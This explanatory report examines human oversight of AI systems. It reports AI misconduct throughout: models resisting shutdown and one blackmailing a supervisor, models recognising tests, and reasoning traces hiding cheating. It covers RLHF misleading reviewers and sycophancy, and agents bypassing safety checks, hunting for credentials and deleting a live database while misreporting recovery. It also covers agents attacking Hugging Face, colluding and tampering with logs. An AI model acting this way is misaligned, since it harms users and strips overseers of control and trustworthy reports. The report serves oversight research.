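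Rerunning a fixed set of old scans every week helps to identify why a tool's accuracy has fallen. If the results on those scans change by more than the usual variation between runs, the tool or its software has changed, and returning to the previous version might fix the problem. If the results stay the same while accuracy on new scans falls, the patients, the scanners or the standard for a correct answer have probably changed, and retraining by the vendor might fix the problem.

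### What regulators allow

Aviation regulators mostly accept systems that are trained before deployment and exclude those that continue to learn in operation. Under the FAA's approach, a manufacturer may collect data in service and train an improved version, but every new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often the manufacturer can release updates. The FAA treats systems that learn in operation as a research topic and says they may eventually need new rules, such as recurrent certification.

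The European regulator, EASA, took a similar position in its 2024 guidance, which covers only models frozen at approval. It also said it would at first exclude AI from the two most critical classes of aircraft function. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying the proposal prevents "adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". Learning has to happen offline. Manufacturers introduce the results through controlled, documented changes and have to monitor systems in service for declining performance. A second proposal would connect these specifications to existing aviation rules.

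In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by August 12. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and to operations where no person may be present. This doesn't by itself allow systems to keep learning in use, since a developer can train a system by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before approval. The third issue was still a proposal when EASA described it to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September.

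The FDA (2024), which regulates medical devices in the United States, offers manufacturers a way to have changes approved in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its application to market a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again, Mondaq explains, provided that it follows the plan and documents the work. The FDA's guidance sets out three parts:

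1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the reasons for them. It also states whether updates will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same one. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the criteria that a new version has to meet, and says how users will learn of the change.
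3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

For the CT tool, the plan might propose retraining on images from a new scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 95% of bleeds in test scans the developers have never used, without performing worse on the older scanners. If the new version fails, the vendor can't release it under the plan. A change the plan doesn't describe, such as detecting skull fractures as well, would need a new application.

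This works well for planned updates, and it makes the manufacturer commit to a standard before seeing the results. It works less well for the problem Bansal and colleagues identified. The update that reduced the tool's errors from 200 to 150 could pass any test of the tool alone, because the harm appears only when a radiologist works with it. A plan could address this by testing radiologists with both versions, or at least by requiring the vendor to tell radiologists where the new errors are.

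### The cost of freezing

Critics object that a frozen system in a changing world is itself a hazard. Vela and colleagues' results support this objection, as does the surge in alerts from Epic's sepsis model early in the pandemic. A rule that slows updates also delays repairs. If the approved version has a known security hole or dangerous error, keeping it can be riskier than changing it.

The formula for errors left can be used to compare a frozen tool with an updated one. In the earlier case, the tool had a 2% error rate, the radiologist noticed 80% of the errors, and 56 were left. If drift raises a frozen tool's error rate to 3% and the additional errors are of a familiar kind, she still notices 80%, and 83 remain. An update might bring the error rate back to 2% but change which cases the tool gets wrong, so that at first she notices only half of the errors. Then 110 remain, and the number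 falls back to 56 as she gets to know the new version.

In this example the update is worse at first but better in the long run. If the vendor releases an update every month and the radiologist needs three months to learn each version's weak spots, she never gets the long-run benefit, and freezing is better. But drift can also produce unfamiliar errors. If this means she notices only 60% of the frozen tool's errors, about 138 remain and the update is better from the start. Freezing the parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that an overseer's experience stays valid.

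The objection is an argument against leaving a system frozen indefinitely, but a much weaker one for letting it learn continuously, because a series of tested versions can also follow a changing world, with some delay. Where the world changes faster than anyone can test, as with spam or fraud, continuous learning may be worth the risk if errors do little harm and can be reversed. Overseers need to know which version they are using and when it changed, and they need to be able to go back to the previous one. They also need time to learn each version before the next arrives, unless the next is an urgent repair.

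Conventional software has often failed to meet these modest requirements. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing's original safety analysis was based on MCAS moving the 737 MAX's stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, and some FAA engineers who had relied on the original figure learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash.

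## Independence between the system and its overseer

Human oversight assumes that watching or correcting a system changes nothing about its behaviour beyond the correction itself, and that the system doesn't change the overseer's judgement or skill. A thermostat meets both assumptions. It turns the heating on at the same temperature whether or not anyone is watching, and living with one doesn't make people worse at telling when a room is cold.

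Freezing the approved version does not guarantee that it will behave in use as it did in testing, or that its overseer will keep noticing the same share of errors. A model with fixed parameters can still respond differently to an input that looks like a test, in which case the approval tests describe only how it behaves in tests. A radiologist can also lose skill while the CT tool stays the same, which lowers d, the share of errors she notices.

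Conventional software has sometimes behaved differently when observed. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Somebody had to write that rule into the software, but a learned system can come to behave differently under observation without anyone programming it to.

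### When an interruption becomes training data

In reinforcement learning, an interruption can change the reward from which the system learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. A trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted the boxes brought in, and the shutdowns were only meant to keep the robot dry.

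A robot might learn to disable its stop button. It can also learn to seek interruptions, for example if the person who interrupts it by carrying it indoors always sets it down beside an easy, well-rewarded job.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias, so it is not a safe remedy. Suppose a safety driver takes the wheel whenever overtaking is about to go wrong, and engineers delete those trips. The remaining data contain only manoeuvres that ended well, so overtaking looks safer than it is.

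Their own solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, and not as something that happens in its surroundings. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With interruptions, the probability that the agent takes an action is

P(action) = θ × I × P_int(action) + (1 − θ × I) × P_own(action)

The symbol I indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because an operator has pressed the button. θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. P_int is the policy the agent follows while interrupted, such as stopping, and P_own is its own policy. The agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during learning, its choices eventually become as good as those of the best policy in a world without interruptions. This means the agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt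 it again.

The definition lets θ start below 1 and rise towards it. If every interruption took effect, the agent might never find out what happens in the situations where people intervene. The button therefore has to fail sometimes while the agent is learning, which is a drawback in a safety device.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of the value of each action and move it towards a target after each step:

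Q-learning's target = reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa's target = reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here γ is a discount on later rewards, which can be set to 1 for the warehouse robot. Stepping outside earns no reward itself. The best next action is to carry a box, worth 1, so Q-learning values stepping outside at 1 even if a person often shuts the robot down there. Sarsa uses what happened next, and since the robot carried a box half the time and was shut down the other half, its estimate settles around 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided the agent keeps exploring every action, and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by updating it with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of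 the one the interruption imposed.

They left open whether the result extends to policy search, in which developers adjust a whole policy directly to increase its total reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that policy search that simply maximises reward takes interruptions into account. It can favour policies that hide from oversight or disable an off switch in advance. Large language models usually learn from rewards through methods of this kind, so the reassuring result for Q-learning doesn't cover them. If a company scores every task that a person stopped as a failure, training rewards whatever makes people less likely to stop the agent.

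Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores every change to its actions will fail to notice and avoid damage to itself. When several agents learn together, each may learn from interruptions to the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) proposes a new definition of safe interruptibility for that case, because the original does not naturally extend to it.

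### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible agent disregards interruptions. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked instead for an agent that has an incentive to allow them. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

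Suppose the robot estimates that its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability ε | 6 − 10ε |

A perfect judge stops the action whenever it would do harm, so deferring keeps the gains and removes the losses. A person who errs with probability ε sometimes blocks a good action, which reduces the expected value by 0.6 × ε × 10, and sometimes allows a bad one, which reduces it by 0.4 × ε × 10, for a total of 10ε. Deferring therefore beats acting only while ε is below 0.4. If the person pressed the switch at random, ε would be 0.5 and deferring would be worth only 1. The robot would have no reason to wait for her decision,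 because it would carry no information about whether the action was good.

The limit of 0.4 is the robot's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours acting should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would. So a robot that is 99% sure of its action should defer only to a person who errs less than 1% of the time, and one that is completely certain should never defer to anyone who might err.

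People would sometimes not want a robot to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot can be certain and wrong, and then its certainty removes its reason to accept the correction it needs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people's judgement is limited, a robot will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Developers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose actions poorly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves a mathematical model of the robot's choice for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on just five statistics.

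Ensuring that the robot's beliefs are right is much harder. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. The assistant believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and people mishear, misspeak and deceive themselves more often than that.

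Neth also distinguishes listening to the user from deferring to them. An assistant may always gain by hearing the user's answer if it remains free to ignore that answer. Whether it obeys depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. The game was meant to spare developers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, but specifying a correct prior about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

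A programming mistake can do the same damage. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where an action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, depending on a fact that only she knows, and the safe alternative is worth 1. In one system in ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty system therefore expects at least 2 from the action whatever the fact is. Nothing she could tell it would change its choice, so it ignores her order to stop. Half of the faulty systems then cause a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the sound systems can add to it.

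Hard-coding the system to obey a stop order restores a positive average, unless the system can avoid the situations where the button works. Rewarding it for shutting down is no better. If the reward is large, even a sound system switches itself off, and if it is exact compensation for the reward lost by shutting down, any small advantage in avoiding the button is enough to make the system avoid it. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small, verified module rather than on the system's whole model of what people want. The verified backup controllers in run-time assurance follow the same principle.

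The person's knowledge matters as well as her judgement. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an agent with private information may avoid shutdown even when it wants what the person wants and she is perfectly rational, because it may know something that would have changed her mind. The proof in *Human Control* (2023) that such an agent shuts down when it should requires four conditions. One is that the agent knows what the person has observed. Another, which few overseers could guarantee, is that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

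### Do current models resist being stopped?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts how much these results about idealised agents imply about real ones. For example, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that certain agents will try to prevent a shutdown whenever they prefer what would happen if they stayed on. One of his premises is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button. A developer could try to build an agent for which that premise is false.

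Thorstad also examines what he regards as the most comprehensive experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 prevented the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

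Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also said how to comply, and also when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. Thorstad infers that much of the effect came from unclear instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems, and no harm depended on the outcome. He adds that one study of one task can't show what would happen in a catastrophe.

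That is a fair criticism of the experiment as evidence about catastrophe, but it offers less reassurance about ordinary oversight. A person who wants to stop an agent may be in a hurry, and her instruction may well conflict with one she gave earlier. A model that stops only when the wording is clear has to infer what she wants, and it can infer wrongly.

### Recognising a test

All of these experiments were tests, and models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The study found that a new kind of training reduced covert rule-breaking in o3 from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. But during one training run, the rate at which the model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This awareness also made covert behaviour rarer, and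 the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Later system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's testing, report the same difficulty. In a 2025 automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity that they associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in some tests. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), an early version recognised tests so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

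How far this distorts a test depends on two things: how often the model recognises tests, and how much its behaviour changes when it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

measured rate = (1 − r) × m₀ + r × m₁

where m₀ is the rate when the model takes the situation for real and m₁ is the rate when it recognises a test. Suppose m₀ is 2% and the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises. At r = 20.6% the test measures 1.6%, which is a modest error. At r = 80% it measures 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate. If the model behaves the same either way, r makes no difference at all.

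An experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic suggests that a model's behaviour can differ a lot between situations it calls real and those it calls tests. As Thorstad recounts, they gave a Claude 4 model fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. When the model had to state whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs it said were real and 6.5% of those it said were tests. This is a correlation. The model sorted the runs itself, so whatever led it to call a run real may also have led it to blackmail.

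Recognising a test does not prove that a system intends to deceive. Many tests are easy to recognise because they are contrived, with details such as a compromising secret in an inbox and an imminent deadline. A model trained on a great deal of text, including papers about AI tests, can notice this as a person would. It may say so and then behave as it would have anyway. Even a change in behaviour can have an innocent explanation. A pilot may take risks in a simulator that she wouldn't take with passengers, without trying to deceive the examiner. To show that a system deliberately deceives its testers, researchers would need evidence that it changes its behaviour in order to influence their conclusions.

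Test results mislead an overseer when the system behaves differently in use, whatever the cause of the difference. Volkswagen deliberately made its cars behave differently in tests than on the road, but the results would have been just as misleading if the difference had been an accident.

### Reading the reasoning

Researchers usually detect that a model has recognised a test by reading its reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A trace is monitorable to the extent that a reader, human or machine, can use it to tell when the model is misbehaving. Traces are an attractive basis for oversight because they may reveal a bad plan before the model carries it out.

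A reasoning trace doesn't always mention what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

Training can also make traces less informative. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for showing an intention to cheat in its trace, it kept cheating but the trace often no longer showed the intention. Grading the trace had made it another output for training to optimise. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable. This leaves an overseer with less evidence, but it doesn't show that the model is concealing anything, since a trace can also become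 harder to follow because it is shorter or less like ordinary prose.

A loss of monitorability also makes it harder to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. If the share of traces that mention a test falls from 20% to 5%, the percentages alone don't show whether the model recognises fewer tests or recognises as many and mentions them less.

### Training on approval

The assumption can also fail when the system changes the overseer's judgement. Training that rewards a model for people's approval can cause this, because people can approve only of what looks right to them.

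Suppose a model makes two kinds of error equally often, and reviewers notice 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, or 60% overall. Out of 100 errors, they approve 5 of the first kind and 35 of the second. If the next version learns from the approved answers and reproduces errors in that proportion, reviewers will notice only 37.5% of its errors. This drop can happen without anyone intending it and without the model trying to deceive reviewers.

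*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) demonstrated the effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of training on approval. People with limited time judged a model's answers to questions about a long text and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. In the example of 10,000 cases and 200 errors, a 24-point fall in d, from 80% to 56%, would raise the number of remaining errors from 56 to about 99, even though the system had become no less accurate.

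The models in that study are old, and reviewers with more time would presumably have caught more. In a follow-up the same year, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users' feedback. Even if only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models could learn to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the rest properly. A reviewer who examined a random sample of conversations would see mostly good behaviour.

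Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a cycle. An overseer who is tired of approving an agent's requests starts to accept any fluent explanation. If the developer counts her approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not claim to have measured the whole cycle.

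### Agreement and persuasion

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them, is partly a result of the same training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed the human preferences that developers use to train assistants. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People, and the models trained to imitate their preferences, sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Users' ratings also contributed to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

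Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Mitchell and colleagues note that users still preferred and trusted the sycophantic models more, and cite research on real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality while they rated the conversations favourably. So satisfaction surveys won't reveal this kind of harm.

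Sycophancy is especially harmful to oversight when the overseer asks the system for a second opinion. If a radiologist tells a chatbot that a bright patch is probably a shadow and asks whether it agrees, a sycophantic answer repeats her judgement in better prose, which makes her feel surer without giving her any new evidence.

Models can also change people's minds. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The paper is a preprint, and an overseer, unlike a donor, has a duty to be sceptical and may have other evidence. Still, the result weakens any plan in which the overseer gets her information mainly by talking to the system she oversees. The danger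 is greatest if she asks it to justify a doubtful decision, because it may argue very well for a wrong one.

### Skills that fade

A system can weaken an overseer's skill by doing the work that used to keep her in practice, even if nothing it tells her is misleading. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and at some point loses her sense of when a clause is missing. The article argues that better AI makes oversight weaker because people hand over more of the work and get less practice. Mitchell and colleagues add that beginners who use AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

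The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started to use AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were highly experienced.

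Critics have pointed out that this was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, which is also lower than the earlier unaided rate. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as trials have generally found, loss of skill alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload probably contributed.

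Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose much skill. She may instead have become less attentive in examinations without AI because she had got used to its prompts. If so, her attention might recover within days of switching the AI off, whereas lost skill would take retraining. Other evidence is weaker still. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but a brain measurement during essay writing is little help in predicting whether an overseer would miss an error.

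People have long worried that conventional automation erodes skill, as Bainbridge's process operators and airline pilots illustrate. An autopilot took over the handling of the aircraft but left much of the judgement to the crew. A language model can also take over the judgement, including reading and weighing the evidence that the overseer's review depends on.

### Restoring independence

Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, such as past tasks with the original files, clutter and vague instructions. They can then mix the tests with real cases and ask people or another model to pick out the tests. If the guesses are no better than chance, the system probably has trouble recognising the tests too, though it might detect cues that the judges missed. A report should also give separate rates of misbehaviour for the tests that the system seemed to recognise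 and those it didn't. A large difference would be a warning even if the overall rate were low.

Even good tests need to be compared with evidence from deployment. If tests put the rate of rule violations at 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 real tasks should contain about five violations, and 15 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The sample has to be random and unannounced. Reviewers have to be able to recognise a violation and may miss some, so the count is best read as a minimum. This method can't be the only safeguard where a single violation would be disastrous, because it detects violations only after the harm has happened.

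Developers can keep approval signals out of training, just as they keep some tests hidden from a coding agent, and use the decisions of at least some overseers only to measure the system. They could reward the system for outcomes instead, such as whether a later scan confirmed the bleed, but this is slower and impossible for tasks with no clear outcome. Keeping approvals out of training also means giving up corrections that would have improved the system, and overseers like to know that their corrections have an effect. Alternatively, developers can train on approvals but check a sample of them against a more careful review. If approvals rise while the careful reviewers' verdicts stay the same, the system has become better at winning approval but not at the work. Developers who want to use reasoning traces as evidence should likewise avoid rewarding or penalising what they contain.

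Overseers also need regular practice without the system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend exercises in which people do the task unaided, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. The World Economic Forum article argues that employers should make such practice an institutional requirement, like the flying pilots do without autopilot, rather than leave it to individuals. If a hospital already hides the CT tool's output on a random tenth of scans to measure the tool's influence, those scans can also serve as practice. Once the right answers are known, the radiologists' accuracy on those scans would also show whether their skill is fading.

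Nobody has established how much practice is enough. Where the tool catches more bleeds, some patients would be worse off if the hospital withheld its output entirely, so the radiologists should still see it before they finalise the report. Managers also have to avoid using the results to rank staff, because radiologists who fear for their jobs will find ways to do well on the measured scans, and their work on those scans would then differ from their work when nobody is measuring it.

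## Intervention that arrives in time and works

A radiologist who has kept her skill and independence will notice more of the CT tool's errors, but this helps the patient only if the radiologist can still act on them. In the formula for errors left, t is the share of noticed errors that she can act on in time, and s is the share of those interventions that work.

### Time to react, stop and undo

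The reaction margin is the time to spare when someone intervenes:

reaction margin = time until harm − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the tool misses a bleed and treatment stops being useful four hours after the scan. If the radiologist opens the scan after 30 minutes, finds the bleed in 5 and reaches the ward by phone in another 10, the margin is 3 hours and 15 minutes. The driver in the Florida crash had a few seconds at best. If the margin is negative, the intervention comes too late, no matter how good the overseer's judgement is.

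Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene, as Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance. Complexity can also prevent timely intervention. A person can read a language model's change to a large program slowly and still not know what it will affect, because even the program's developers often don't know. Harm can then occur before she has decided whether to intervene.

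A system is stoppable if a command to stop halts everything the system has started, including copies of itself and jobs on other machines. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state without unacceptable expense or effort before the change does harm. Reversibility widens the reaction margin by postponing the harm. For example, if an email program holds every message for a minute before sending it, the sender has an extra minute to notice that a message is addressed to the wrong person.

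### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of automated trading. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The function had once stopped trading when an order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disabled that check, and nobody had retested the function. Knight's system made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders and left the company with roughly $6.65 billion in positions it didn't want.

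That is about 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed that limit within the first second.

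Engineers first tried to repair the system by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which made things worse by activating the old function on those too. The system stayed connected to the market while the engineers looked for the fault, and Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

Knight had much more time to react before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, and the market didn't open until 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

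The orders went out too fast for anyone to contain the loss once the market opened. Machine learning played no part, and an automatic check would have been easy to write because the router had a fixed purpose. The SEC suggests comparing the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it. The router sent out millions of orders after receiving 212, which would have exceeded any sensible threshold. An AI agent is harder to check this way because one request may legitimately lead to ten actions or a thousand, and some will be of kinds nobody listed beforehand.

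### What agents change

Agents act far more slowly than Knight's router, but still too fast for a person to follow closely. If a person takes 30 seconds to respond, an agent that acts every 2 seconds takes 15 actions in that time. If 20 copies work in parallel, they take 300, and the overseer then has to find out which actions mattered.

Each step an agent takes may look reasonable by itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of its coding agent's misbehaviour. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Such actions affect systems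 that other people use, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't undo the effects.

Agents also look for another way when something blocks them. In the same log, an agent that hit a login error began searching files for other credentials. When a safety check rejected a software release, an agent tried again with an option that skips the check. An overseer who refuses one action therefore can't assume she has stopped the plan. Passi and Singh add that a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

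In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application and, by his account, had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the database with one command, so he had no time to intervene. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. His instruction hadn't prevented the deletion, and he would have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

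### A thousand requests a day

The obvious protection is to make the agent ask before it acts. An overseer who gets 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks and does nothing else. In that time she must read the command, work out what it will affect and decide whether the user wanted it.

Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Inserting known errors and measuring how many people catch is a better test of how carefully they review.

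Partway through a coding session, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid professional testers a permission request in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a second AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

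The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than 6. The testers were a poor backup for the classifier because they tended to miss the same commands.

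The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, so people at work may well do better. Anthropic also sells the product and has an interest in showing that it needs fewer interruptions. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and a catch rate of 13.6% could rise a lot and still be low.

Many users get rid of the requests. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and many of these were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that relies on its staff to approve each action should find out how many still see the requests.

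### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users tend to move from approving actions to watching and interrupting. In the sessions that Anthropic studied for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

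Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from checking every action beforehand, which rarely requires interrupting, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical of the same figures and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rise of four percentage points is hard to interpret because people interrupt for many reasons. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The study also didn't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

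The length of an agent's turn limits what a user can prevent by interrupting it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. In a turn of that length, a user who needs 30 seconds to respond can interrupt only the errors that the agent makes in the first 15 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026. These leave enough time to interrupt but require users to pay attention for longer than they can, since people in the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited could sustain attention for only about half an hour.

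On Anthropic's public interface, through which other companies build agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. People were therefore less involved in complex tasks, where an error would be harder to trace.

### When nobody notices for days

Two incidents in July 2026 show that noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had shared an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents had developed a general way to cheat in the evaluation within four hours. They also tried to tamper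 with the logs that would have shown an overseer what they were doing.

According to OpenAI, the whole incident lasted from July 7 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI's technical report says the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on July 20. A faster way to stop the agents would have made no difference while nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. An overseer watching a single agent would have seen little of the attack, and shutting down that agent would have left hundreds running.

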